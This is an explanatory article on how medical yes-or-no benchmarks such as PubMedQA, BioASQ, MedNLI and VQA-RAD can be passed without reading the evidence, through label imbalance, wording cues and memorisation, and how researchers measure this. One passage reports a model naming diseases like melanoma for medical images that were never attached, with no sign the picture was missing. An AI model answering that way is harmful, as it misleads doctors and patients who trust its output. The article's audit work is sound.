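# Medical language-model benchmarks that can be answered without the evidence they claim to test

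## What a yes-or-no clinical benchmark claims to test

A clinical benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with known answers, which researchers use to score a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language). In many of these benchmarks, each question comes with material such as a research abstract, a line from a patient's notes or a chest X-ray. The model must answer "yes" or "no", or sometimes "maybe". Researchers generally take a high score to mean that the model can reason from such material. That conclusion holds only if the model needed the material to answer, and many of the questions could be answered without it.

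The first example in *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is the question "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Statins are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can follow heart surgery. The question is the title of a surgical study, and it comes with the study's abstract, minus the conclusion. The study covered 221 patients who had bypass surgery at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation developed in 16% of those who had taken statins and 33% of those who had not (p = 0.005, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if statins made no difference). The correct answer is yes.

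A model can reach the answer "yes" by reading the abstract, finding the two groups and comparing 16% with 33%. It can also get there without the abstract. A model trained on the medical literature may have learned that statins were thought to prevent atrial fibrillation, and the surgeons open their abstract with earlier work to that effect. Failing that, the model can guess "yes" because that is the most common answer in the dataset. All three methods produce the same word and earn the same credit under accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

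### Items, constructs and shortcuts

An *item* is one benchmark question together with its evidence and its correct answer, or *label*. The *evidence* is the abstract, note, record or image that the answer is supposed to depend on. In the statin item, the evidence is the shortened abstract.

The *construct* is the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, here the ability to draw a conclusion from study results. Nobody can observe such an ability directly. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compare it with depression, which psychologists infer from a questionnaire. A questionnaire that focused on sleep and appetite and left out low mood would be a poor one even if its scores predicted diagnoses.

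*Construct validity* is the degree to which facts and theory support reading a score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure. PubMedQA has high construct validity if models score well by using the supplied study results rather than prior knowledge of a treatment such as statins. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

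A *shortcut* is any signal that lets a model score above chance without the reasoning that the item's makers wanted to test. If most of the chest films in a test set show the disease the question asks about, a model that always answers yes will be right more often than not. A *wording cue* is a shortcut in the phrasing of a question or an answer option. In a set of statements about hospital patients, a statement that an organ is normal may be false more often than true.

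*Prior knowledge* means medical facts, such as the reputation of statins, that a model learned in training and that let it answer without reading the evidence. This is not a defect in itself, since doctors have prior knowledge too. *Memorisation* is narrower. It means the model answers because the benchmark item itself was in its training data, for example the statin question together with its answer, "yes". The distinction can blur when the training data included the original surgical article and its conclusion, because the model then learned a medical finding from its proper source, but that finding is also the benchmark's answer.

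### How the main datasets came about

PubMedQA is built from articles whose titles are questions. About 760,000 articles in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical literature, have such titles, and about 120,000 of these have an abstract divided into labelled parts. Such an article is nearly a ready-made test, since its authors pose a question, report results and then answer it in the conclusion. Jin and colleagues removed the conclusion to make the test. Two medical trainees labelled 1,000 items, one with the conclusion in view and the other without it. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any item they could not settle. They also rejected about half of the titles they looked at (1,091 of 2,173) because the questions could not be answered with yes, no or maybe.

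In this expert-labelled set, 55.2% of the labels are yes, 33.8% are no and 11.0% are maybe. On the 500 test items, the annotator who worked without the conclusion scored 78.0%, the annotator who could read it scored 90.4%, and the best model at the time scored 68.1%. The human scores call for a little caution because each annotator's answers helped determine the labels they were scored against.

A program built a much larger companion set of 211,300 items for training, without experts. It took articles whose titles are statements, turned each title into a question, and labeled the question "no" if the title's verb was negative and "yes" otherwise. For example, it turned the claim in one title that liver grafts from selected older donors do not suffer more injury into a question about whether they do, labeled "no". Few researchers give their papers negative titles, so 92.8% of these labels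 are "yes" and 7.2% are "no".

Jin and colleagues present PubMedQA as the first dataset of its kind that requires reasoning over research texts, especially their numbers. They examined 200 items and judged that 96.5% required some handling of quantities, most often a comparison between groups. In 75.5% of the 200, though, the abstract also describes the numbers in words ("significantly lower"), which leaves less to work out. They argue that reasoning is required because they removed the conclusion from each abstract. This shows that the answer isn't stated in the evidence, but not that a model needs the evidence to answer. Every system they compared received the abstract, except a baseline that always answers yes.

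BioASQ, an annual competition that has run since 2012, starts from the question instead. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how biomedical experts at European universities, hospitals and institutes write questions that arise in their own work, some of them yes-or-no. For each question, an expert searches PubMed, picks enough articles to settle it, marks every relevant passage (a *snippet*) and answers from the snippets rather than from personal experience. Experts avoid controversial questions and discard those that the literature cannot settle. According to *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering competition*, the competing systems receive the question along with these "gold" (expert-chosen) articles and snippets in the answering phase. That phase is meant to test whether a system can answer a specialist's question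 from the relevant literature.

The usual example of a yes-or-no question is "Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites?", that is, whether stretches of DNA rich in the letters C and G lie where cells begin to copy a gene. The expert's full answer begins "Yes. It is generally known that".

MedNLI uses clinical notes rather than published literature to test natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, took sentences from the Past Medical History section of notes in MIMIC-III, a large database of de-identified patient records, and gave them to four clinicians. For each sentence, the clinician wrote one statement that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave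 "Patient has type II diabetes" as an example sentence. A true statement might be that the patient has a chronic condition, a possible one that the patient has hypertension, and a false one that the patient's insulin levels are normal without medication.

The work produced 14,049 pairs from 4,683 sentences. The note sentence is the evidence, and the three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) amount to yes, maybe and no, in equal shares. The benchmark claims to test clinical inference, the step from a line of history to what must, may or cannot be true of the patient. However, writing false statements to order leaves cues to the label. Romanov and Shivade print seven sample pairs, and in all three contradictions the invented statement describes a patient in good shape: breathing room air, keeping strict control of glucose, or having a normal aorta. Seven pairs prove little, but Romanov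 and Shivade concede that their procedure left cues of this general kind in the dataset.

VQA-RAD (VQA stands for visual question answering) is an early and still familiar image dataset. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, recruited 15 clinical trainees to write questions about 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen, wording each question as they would for a colleague. Of the freely worded questions, 58% are closed, meaning they allow only a few answers ("Is the heart enlarged?"), and nearly all of these are yes-or-no. The labels are almost exactly even, with 405 yes and 406 no. The dataset is meant to test the ability to read an image well enough to answer a clinician's question about it.

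Lau and colleagues told the trainees that each question had to be answerable from the image alone, but this doesn't establish whether the image is necessary. BioASQ has the same gap. Its experts look for articles that are enough to answer the question, but nobody has to check that the question is hard to answer without them.

Yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs (chest X-rays) are easier to produce in bulk, because hospital databases already record which findings a radiologist reported. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, assembled 2,548 of them from three related collections:

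- 1,400 questions from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 13 findings there are 50 films that show it and 50 that do not, and a further 100 normal films come with a question about any acute abnormality.
- 452 questions from MS-CXR, in which radiologists have drawn a box around the finding. The finding is therefore always present and the label is always yes.
- 696 questions from ReXErr, on whether a sentence from a report describes the film. In 576 of them the sentence contains a planted error.

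Lotfinia and colleagues built the set to check whether accuracy on such questions is evidence that a model uses the image, as other researchers commonly assume. On the block where the label is always yes, a medical language model that received no image scored 91.8%.

### General facts and single patients

A biologist can say whether CpG islands lie at transcription start sites without opening an article. The answer is a general fact that a model could have learned long before it was given the item. The BioASQ procedure probably favours such facts, since an expert who avoids controversy and wants a clear answer in the literature will tend to choose settled knowledge. When Krithara and colleagues gave some questions to a second expert, the two chose largely different documents and snippets (their overlap, measured by F1, was below 50%) but still reached the same or very similar answers. This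 agreement is reassuring about the answers, but it weakens the case for the items as a test of reading, because the answers evidently don't depend on the particular passages supplied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, also conclude that models can answer many BioASQ questions directly from biomedical knowledge.

Some developers remove the evidence on purpose. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes a system that looks up literature before it answers, and tests it on 500 PubMedQA questions without their abstracts so that it has to find its own support. The questions and labels are unchanged from 2019, but the test is now meant to measure finding the right papers instead of drawing a conclusion, and a model that already knows the answer doesn't need to find any. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, consider BioASQ without the gold documents closer to real medical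 use. In one of their runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 88% of the yes-or-no questions correctly with no documents supplied.

"Is the heart enlarged?" is a different sort of question because the answer depends on the patient, and medical knowledge alone cannot supply it. In the 1,400-question block of chest films, each question about a finding is asked about 50 patients who have it and 50 who do not, so a model that receives only the text cannot tell them apart. MedNLI items also concern facts about one patient that no textbook contains, such as whether a particular man is on room air.

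The answer to a question about a scan may be easy to guess, even if nobody can know it without seeing the scan. Some findings are common among hospital patients, and a trainee who writes a question about a scan has often seen something that prompted it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models kept most of their accuracy on VQA-RAD and several other benchmarks without the images.

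PubMedQA falls somewhere between the two. The statin question reads like a question about medicine in general, but the annotators answered yes only if the results in that one paper pointed to yes. Jin and colleagues therefore call the label "not universal but context-dependent". Two studies of the same drug could have the same title and opposite labels. A model without access to the study could still guess its result from how such studies usually turn out, which is probably enough to answer a large share of the items correctly.

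A model that correctly answers a general medical question without seeing the evidence may be using sound medical knowledge, and the only mistake is to call its score a measure of reading. When the questions are about individual patients, a score well above chance without the evidence must come from how common the findings are, cues in the wording or memorised items.

### When someone relies on the score

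Alaa and colleagues argue that a good score on a medical benchmark matters more than a good score on sorting photographs, because the medical score implies general clinical skill. They want hospital systems to test each benchmark against real patient data to see whether it supports the claims people base on it.

Suppose a developer treats a model's PubMedQA accuracy as a measure of its ability to read clinical studies, and uses the model in a tool that summarizes new studies for doctors. The tool is most useful when a result is unexpected, such as when an established drug fails in a new group of patients. In those cases, a model that relies on expectation instead of the study's evidence will report what everybody already believed. It will still have scored well on PubMedQA, because most of the benchmark's questions have the expected answer.

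The same thing can happen with images. Lotfinia and colleagues gave two radiologists 200 questions about chest films, half with the finding present and half with it absent. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems tested scored between 50.0% and 73.0%, including the text-only model that had scored 91.8% on the all-yes block. A hospital that had seen only the 91.8% score would have had no reason to suspect that the model could not process images.

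Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. The model named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and its most frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, such a model could diagnose the patient with skin cancer and give no sign that the picture was missing.

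## How a two-answer test can be passed without the evidence

Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, but only about a fifth of questions with five options. To beat guessing on yes-or-no questions, a model needs only a slight hint about which answer is more likely.

### Constant answers and balanced accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 650 with the label yes and 350 with the label no. PubMedQA's expert-labelled set is not far from this: 62% of its items with a definite answer are yes. A program that prints "yes" every time scores 65%, which is the *constant-answer baseline*. A researcher then runs a language model on the benchmark twice, once with the questions alone and once with the questions and their abstracts, and gets these invented results:

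| | Yes items right (of 650) | No items right (of 350) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 650 | 0 | 65.0% | 50% |
| Model, question only | 624 | 161 | 78.5% | 71% |
| Model, question and evidence | 624 | 280 | 90.4% | 88% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the accuracy on yes items and the accuracy on no items. Given only the question, the model answers 96% of the yes items and 46% of the no items correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 100% on one label and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy would be 50% whatever the mix of labels.

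The model correctly answers 624 of the questions whose answer is yes, both with and without the abstracts, so the whole gain from the evidence is 119 more correct answers on questions whose answer is no. Without the abstracts, it answers yes to 813 of the 1,000 questions, which helps its score because most of the correct answers are yes.

Gohar, Mozumder and colleagues (2026), in *DocTalk*, tested two open models of about eight billion parameters on a much more lopsided set of PubMedQA questions, 92.8% of which had the label yes. Before any extra training, the models scored 93.1% and 93.5%, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes them from a model that always answers yes, which would score 92.8%. But the precision and recall that the paper reports imply that the first model got about 93% of the yes items and about 94% of the no items right, so its balanced accuracy was close to 94%. Its overall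 accuracy was still near 92.8% because it got about as many yes items wrong as no items right.

Raw accuracy can also overstate improvement. After training on questions about hospital discharge summaries, the same model's raw accuracy rose from 93.1% to 97.7%. By the same calculation, its accuracy on items whose correct answer is no fell from about 94% to 90%, and its balanced accuracy hardly changed. Gohar and colleagues warn about the 92.8% baseline and prefer a measure that accounts for both kinds of error, but they still list the 97.7% next to 78.0% for a human expert. The human score comes from the expert-labelled test items, where always answering yes earns only about 55%, so the two scores don't belong in one ranking.

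When one label is rare, balanced accuracy depends heavily on the few items that carry it. If 7.2% of 1,000 items are labelled "no", each of those 72 items moves the score by 0.7 percentage points, so a few mislabelled items can look like a difference between models.

### The retained share

The *retained share* is the part of a model's above-chance performance that survives when researchers remove or damage the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use this formula, written here for the case where the evidence is missing altogether:

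R = 100 × (s_without − c) / (s_with − c)

The two s terms are the model's scores without and with the evidence, and c is the floor, the score of a system given no information. R is 100 if removing the evidence leaves the model's score unchanged, and 0 if the score drops to the floor.

The share of performance a model retains depends heavily on the choice of floor. In the invented example, raw accuracy with a floor of 50% gives 28.5 / 40.4, or about 71%. Raising the floor to the 65% that a constant yes would earn gives 13.5 / 25.4, or 53%. Balanced accuracy, which has a natural floor of 50%, gives 21 / 38, or 55%. The 71% is too high because it credits the model for the mix of labels. With raw accuracy and a 50% floor, a program that always prints "yes" would retain 37% of the model's performance.

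A high R can also mean that a model makes poor use of the abstracts. Two models might both score 70% without the evidence, then 72% and 95%, respectively, with it. With a floor of 50%, R is 91% for the first and 44% for the second, although both benefited equally from shortcuts. R therefore means little unless both scores are reported with it.

### When a model falls back on yes

Models often shift towards one answer when the evidence is missing or damaged. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the passages in BioASQ, they found that almost all the loss in accuracy was on questions whose correct answer was "no". For all but one model, accuracy on "yes" questions stayed between 97% and 100% however the passages were damaged.

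A model that answers yes to every item may still give higher probabilities of "yes" to the items where yes is correct. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and 0.90 on two yes items, and 0.80 and 0.70 on two no items. Every probability is above 0.5, so it answers yes all four times and its balanced accuracy is 50%, even though both yes items rank above both no items.

*AUC* (the area under a curve that plots correct yes answers against false ones) measures that ranking. It is the chance that the model scores a random yes item as more likely yes than a random no item, with ties counting as half. In the four-item example it is 100%, while guessing gives 50%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a general drift towards yes does not affect it. For a system that prints only "yes" or "no", AUC equals balanced accuracy.

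Correcting for a model's constant preference for one answer can change the result a lot. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns from MNLI, a general-language inference benchmark, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items. The retained share was 22% when calculated from raw accuracy, but 49% after they corrected for this preference by subtracting each answer's average score. Raw accuracy would have made the benchmark look much harder to solve without nouns than it was.

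AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a doctor using the model gets only a yes-or-no answer. A model with an AUC of 90% that answers yes for every patient is useless to that doctor unless someone changes its cutoff.

### How much the evidence adds

The underlying question is how much the evidence E adds about the answer Y once the question Q is known. Mutual information, a standard measure of this kind in information theory, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with intercepted coded messages. In the standard theory, these messages are as informative as the plain text because unlimited computation could break the code, but they are useless to anyone who can't break it.

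Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class of models. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p, measured in bits. That comes to 1 bit for p = 0.5, about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. The entropy H(Y|Q) is the lowest average surprise that any model in the class can reach when it receives the question, and H(Y|Q,E) is the lowest it can reach with both question and evidence. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the theory to several inputs, which gives the quantity needed here:

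I(E → Y | Q) = H(Y|Q) − H(Y|Q,E)

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) describes how to estimate such differences. A researcher trains one copy of a model on the questions alone and another on the questions joined to the evidence, computes each copy's average surprisal for the correct answers on held-out items, and subtracts the second average from the first. In theory the result can't be negative, because the class of models being considered must include ones that ignore the evidence. With a single fixed model the result can be negative, because a confusing abstract can make the model's predictions worse.

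In the invented benchmark, each of the model's answers can be treated as a probability equal to how often that answer is right. Without the abstract, the model is right 77% of the time when it says yes and 86% of the time when it says no. Someone who knows only the 65:35 mix of labels has 0.934 bits of uncertainty per item. The model's question-only answer reduces this to 0.745 bits, and its answer with the abstract reduces it to 0.456. The question therefore accounts for 0.189 of the 0.478 bits gained, or 40%, and the evidence adds the other 0.289. The question's share is lower than the shares computed from accuracy because measuring in bits gives extra weight to moving from fairly sure to nearly certain.

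The evidence should be scored by how much it adds once the question is known, because scoring the two separately and subtracting can give the wrong result. SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs based on photo captions, provides an example. The first sentence in each pair (the premise) corresponds to the evidence, and the second (the hypothesis) corresponds to the question. Using the language model BERT, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the pair carried about 1.19 bits about the label, averaged over the three labels. The hypothesis alone carried 0.57 bits, and the premise alone carried practically nothing. Subtraction would therefore give the premise a value of −0.57 bits, while the conditional formula gives it about +0.62. You can't tell from a caption whether an unknown statement is true, but the caption helps a great deal once you have the statement. Similarly, you can't get a yes or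 no from an abstract about statins without a question.

The value can be low because the models in the class can already answer from the question, or because they are too weak to use the evidence. Telling these apart requires looking at the two entropies separately. A value above zero also does not show that the evidence adds much. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns the formula into pass-or-fail tests for datasets, one of which checks that a chosen part of the input is not sufficient by itself. When this test was applied to tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, offensive words alone carried 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits. The dataset passed when the rest of the tweet had to add more than 0.01 bits and failed when it had to add more than 0.1. Anyone testing a medical benchmark this way likewise has to decide how much the abstract should add.

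### Should a single word predict the answer?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose that in a test of language understanding, no single feature, such as the presence of a word, should carry any information about the label. In a yes-or-no test, the chance of yes given any one word should be exactly 50%. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is associated with praise in real reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader considers the context. A model that relies on the word has learned how reviewers write, which a test of understanding should not reward.

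They also model how cues get into a dataset. Start with an ideal pool in which a given word appears equally often with yes and with no. Each time the person collecting items draws one that has the word and the label no, they throw it back with probability r and draw again. Among the items they keep, the chance of yes given the word is

1 / (2 − r)

If writers discard none of the no items that contain a given word, such as "effective" (r = 0), the answer is yes for 50% of the remaining items with that word. If they discard half, it is yes for 67%. Collecting more data by the same method doesn't reduce this bias, but it does make it easier to detect. For a word that appears in n items, the cutoff for a significant lean is 0.5 + z / (2√n), where z depends on how strict the test is. At the usual 1% level (z = 2.33), a word that appears in 100 items must go with yes 62% of the time to show a significant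 lean, compared with 51.2% for a word that appears in 10,000. Testing thousands of words requires a larger z, because some words will pass the cutoff by chance. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on BoolQ, a general set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, many words in the questions leaned towards yes.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that this standard is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because combinations of words can still contain cues. In a training set made up of "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive), each word appears equally often under both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing pairs would leave cues in triples, and so on. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave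 nothing in the dataset to learn.

They consider the standard too strong because people need default assumptions. A sensible reader who is asked who the president is, with no date given, names the current one. A doctor who hears that a patient takes statins likewise assumes high cholesterol until told otherwise.

Their argument is mainly about training data, where removing every default would deprive a model of useful knowledge. A test can be stricter. If a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model draws conclusions from a trial, the designer has good reason to cancel out the drug's reputation, even if it is accurate, whereas a benchmark of medical knowledge should test that reputation. The designer of a reading test also doesn't have to balance every combination of words, only the questions, so that the answer can be predicted from the question and evidence together but not from the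 question alone.

### Why paired questions work

If every question in a benchmark appears equally often with evidence that makes the answer yes and evidence that makes it no, any system that receives only the question scores 50%.

Suppose a question appears n times with evidence for yes and n times with evidence for no. Without the evidence, the system receives the same input all 2n times, so it answers yes with the same probability a each time (0 or 1 if it always gives the same answer to the same question). On average it gets a × n of the yes items and (1 − a) × n of the no items right, which add up to n, half of the total, whatever the value of a. The same holds for every other question, even if n differs between them, so the system's average score on the whole benchmark is 50%.

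Medical knowledge doesn't help the system, and neither does having memorised every question. Its balanced accuracy and AUC are also 50%, because its scores have the same distribution on yes items as on no items. In the previous formula, H(Y|Q) is one bit, so any performance above chance must depend on the evidence.

An even split over the whole benchmark gives no such protection. Imagine 500 questions about one finding, present in 80% of the films, and 500 about another, present in 20%. The labels split 50:50, but a model that always answers yes about the first finding and no about the second scores 80% without looking at a film. VQA-RAD's labels are even only overall. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about questions on ordinary photographs. In the dataset it aimed to repair, the answer was yes for 98% of questions that began "Is there a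 clock" and no for 69% of those that began "Is the man standing".

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) applied the paired design to clip-art scenes in *Yin and Yang*. On an existing set of yes-or-no questions, always answering yes scored 68%, and a neural network that saw only the questions scored over 78%. The team then showed workers a scene and its question and asked them to flip the answer by changing the scene as little as possible. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. On the new set, answering from the question alone did no better than chance.

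Real pairings are rarely complete. About 6% of the items in the new test set could not be altered to reverse the answer (the clip-art library had no rain, for example), and in another 15% the majority answer to the altered scene was not the intended one. If a system could guess the answers to all of these roughly 20% of items from the question and still got half of the rest, it would score 60%, so the realistic ceiling for shortcuts in the question is 60%, not 50%. Pairing photographs was harder. Workers had to pick a similar picture with a different answer from 24 candidates, and for 22% of the questions they found none. Medical images are likely to be closer to photographs than to clip art in this respect.

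### What pairing leaves open

The proof covers only systems that see the question alone, but the evidence may also contain a cue. Suppose a designer keeps the original abstracts for the yes items and rewrites their results sections to create the no items. If the rewriting leaves a trace, such as a slightly awkward sentence or a number that no longer matches the rest, a model can score 100% by spotting the edited abstracts and ignoring the question.

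Images contain such traces too. *When More is Less* (2023) describes how pooling data from several hospitals can tie the disease label to the hospital. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model that recognises which hospital an image came from has a clue to the diagnosis. Giving each hospital the same disease rate often helped in those experiments, but not always.

A designer can guard against cues in the evidence by also pairing each abstract with two questions, one it answers yes and one it answers no. A system that sees only the evidence then scores 50%, by the same proof with question and evidence swapped.

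A model may still pass without reasoning, by comparing only the wording of the two texts. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave BERT just the words that the two SNLI sentences had in common, and these still carried 0.42 bits of information about the entailment items, where the second sentence follows from the first. On a medical item, a model could match "reduce" in the question to "significantly lower" in the abstract even though the two refer to different outcomes. A model may also have memorised the full item, evidence included, or recognise a published study from its abstract and recall the conclusion.

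### Where the cues come from

Many cues arise because the question writer already knows the answer. People who write questions about a photograph tend to ask about what is in it. Goyal and colleagues give the example that people ask whether there is a clock tower only when they can see one. In the photograph dataset, answering yes to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. The same influence affects a trainee who writes questions while looking at a scan and a biologist who writes a question after reading the paper that answers it.

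Other cues come from making the negative items by a different procedure from the positive ones. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied datasets whose workers wrote true, possible and false statements to order, as MedNLI's clinicians also did. Workers in a hurry found recipes:

- For a false statement, they added a negation ("A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks") or had somebody sleep, which contradicts almost any activity.
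- For a true statement, they made the original vaguer or cut words from it. In SNLI, 8.8% of the true statements used only words from the original sentence, against 0.2% of the others.
- For a statement that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail, so these statements ran longer.

Some of the workers' habits came from the instructions. The worked example for SNLI gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true statement about two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of a true statement in the finished dataset. Using language models instead of workers does not remove the problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave two language models the instructions for MNLI, with examples from the dataset, and had them write new statements. Of the false statements, 39% contained a negation word, but none did when the instructions ruled out the familiar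 cues.

A question's wording can hint at a negative answer even after a designer has removed the negation. Jin and colleagues' liver-graft question omits the "not" of the original title but still asks whether the grafts have "significantly more" injury. That phrase comes naturally after "do not have", so a model could perhaps learn to associate it with the answer "no".

Disease prevalence is a cue that careful wording can't remove. If 5% of the films in a hospital archive show a collapsed lung and a benchmark samples them without balancing the answers, a model that always answers no scores 95% on that question. A benchmark built only from films on which a radiologist has marked a finding has the opposite problem, too many yes answers. The name of the disease then works as a wording cue, because each disease has its own rate.

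In research literature, too, one answer is more common than the other, because titles tend to announce positive results. The statement titles that PubMedQA converted into questions follow this pattern. Titles originally written as questions have more evenly split answers, probably because authors use a question mark when the matter is in real doubt, but yes is still more common. A model trained on millions of titles has had many chances to learn this.

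## Classifiers trained on the wording of the question alone

Cues like these are hard to find by reading items one at a time. A statement that a patient has a normal heart rhythm looks unremarkable, and only a count over thousands of statements reveals that the ones about normal findings are usually false. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) makes the general point that people checking a dataset judge examples singly, while a model can learn patterns that recur across it. Researchers therefore look for such cues by training a question-only classifier, which learns to predict the label from the text of the question without receiving the evidence. If it does better on new items than a constant answer would, the questions must give away some of the answers.

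### Building the classifier

Feng and colleagues describe the basic procedure. The researcher decides which part of each item to keep, cuts the rest from both the training and test items, trains a new model on the reduced training items and scores it on the reduced test items. For PubMedQA, this would mean deleting the abstracts and keeping the questions and labels. The researcher trains a new model instead of reusing an old one because, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, a model trained on complete items may behave strangely when part of its input is missing. The researcher then can't tell whether that model's answers reflect the missing evidence or the unfamiliar format.

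The simplest version counts the words in each question, usually scaling down the counts of words found in nearly every question (TF-IDF), and learns a weight for each word. Suppose "normal" has a weight of +1.2 towards "no" and "history" a weight of −0.3. A question containing both words scores 0.9, which the standard logistic formula, 1 / (1 + e^−0.9), converts to a 71% chance of "no". The model ignores word order and starts with no medical knowledge. A researcher can inspect its weights to see which words predict the label.

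A stronger version trains a pretrained language model further on the questions and labels (*fine-tuning*). It can find cues in phrasing or word combinations that a simple word count misses. But its success is harder to interpret, because it also draws on medical facts from its earlier training. A correct answer may come from a wording cue or from earlier training data showing that statins were thought to prevent atrial fibrillation. Even a word-count model can learn from the training items that questions about a certain drug usually have the answer yes.

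Related items have to stay together, in either the training set or the test set. Romanov and Shivade kept each sentence from a patient's notes in only one of MedNLI's training, development and test sets. When a benchmark's questions are made by filling in templates, the researcher keeps all questions from one template together. Otherwise the classifier can memorise which label goes with which template, and its score will not show whether the cue works on new templates. Grouping doesn't remove every connection. For example, four clinicians wrote all of MedNLI's statements, so their habits appear in both the training and test sets. Training on three clinicians' statements and testing on the fourth's would show how much the cues depend on who wrote the statements.

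Researchers have also trained question-only classifiers on BioASQ. Because BioASQ adds questions every year, they can train a classifier on questions from early years and test it on later ones. A related classifier uses surface features of Spanish medical examinations.

A shuffled-label check helps catch mistakes in the experiment. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels to the questions, then repeats the training and testing. Shuffling breaks any link between wording and label, so the classifier should score at about chance. A score clearly above chance would suggest a fault, such as test labels leaking into training.

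The researcher then compares the real score with the constant-answer baseline, using a confidence interval. On 100 test items, a question-only accuracy of 68% has a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 77%. If 62% of the labels are yes, that result could easily come from a classifier no better than always answering yes. Related items widen the interval, because ten questions from one template carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, a study of tests for AI agents, therefore resample whole groups of related records. In this method, called a grouped bootstrap, a computer repeatedly draws groups at random with replacement and recalculates the score. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

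### How researchers found the cues in MedNLI

Romanov and Shivade tested their own dataset, MedNLI, this way in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues had recently found cues to the labels in SNLI and MNLI, the general-language datasets whose procedure MedNLI copied. Romanov and Shivade therefore trained the same kind of classifier on the clinicians' statements without the note sentences. It reached an F1 of 61.9, compared with 67.0 on SNLI and 53.9 on MNLI. F1 combines precision and recall, but it equals accuracy when every item gets exactly one label and the counts for all labels are pooled. Guessing among MedNLI's three equally common labels would score 33.3.

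The classifier given only the statement scored 61.9%, ten points higher than a system built on 35 hand-made features that was given both sentences (51.9%). InferSent, the best of the baseline neural networks, was also given both sentences and scored 73.5%. The statement-only classifier's gain over guessing was therefore 71% of InferSent's. Romanov and Shivade reported the statement-only result among their paper's limitations and did not identify the cues behind it.

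Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, first repeated the control with fastText, a simple classifier that averages learned representations of words. It labelled 890 of the 1,422 test statements correctly, or 62.6%. If the statements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 65%, so chance cannot explain the result.

To find which terms were responsible, they calculated the *pointwise mutual information* of each term w and label l:

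PMI(w, l) = log₂ [ p(w, l) / (p(w) × p(l)) ]

PMI is 0 if a term is as common under a label as it is across all statements. A term that appears only in false statements has a PMI of log₂ 3, or about 1.58, because a third of all statements are false. Herlihy and Rudinger added 50 to every raw count so that rare terms would not dominate, and treated medical phrases such as "normal heart rhythm" as single terms. The table shows the patterns they found and the classifier's results on the 474 test statements for each label.

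| Label | Typical content | Examples | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (true) | General terms for something specific in the note, words about treatment, duration or likelihood | "comorbidities", "high risk", "possible" | 255 (54%) |
| Neutral (possible) | Common conditions and habits that might accompany or cause the illness | "smoking", "obesity", "joint pain" | 290 (61%) |
| Contradiction (false) | Denials and normal findings | "no history of cancer", "normal blood sugars" | 345 (73%) |

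Eight of the fifteen terms most closely tied to false statements begin with "normal". But each of the fifteen appears in fewer than one in 200 of the false statements, so the classifier must have combined many small cues. Length was not one of them, because statements in MedNLI averaged between five and six words for every label, unlike in SNLI, where the statements that might be true were longer.

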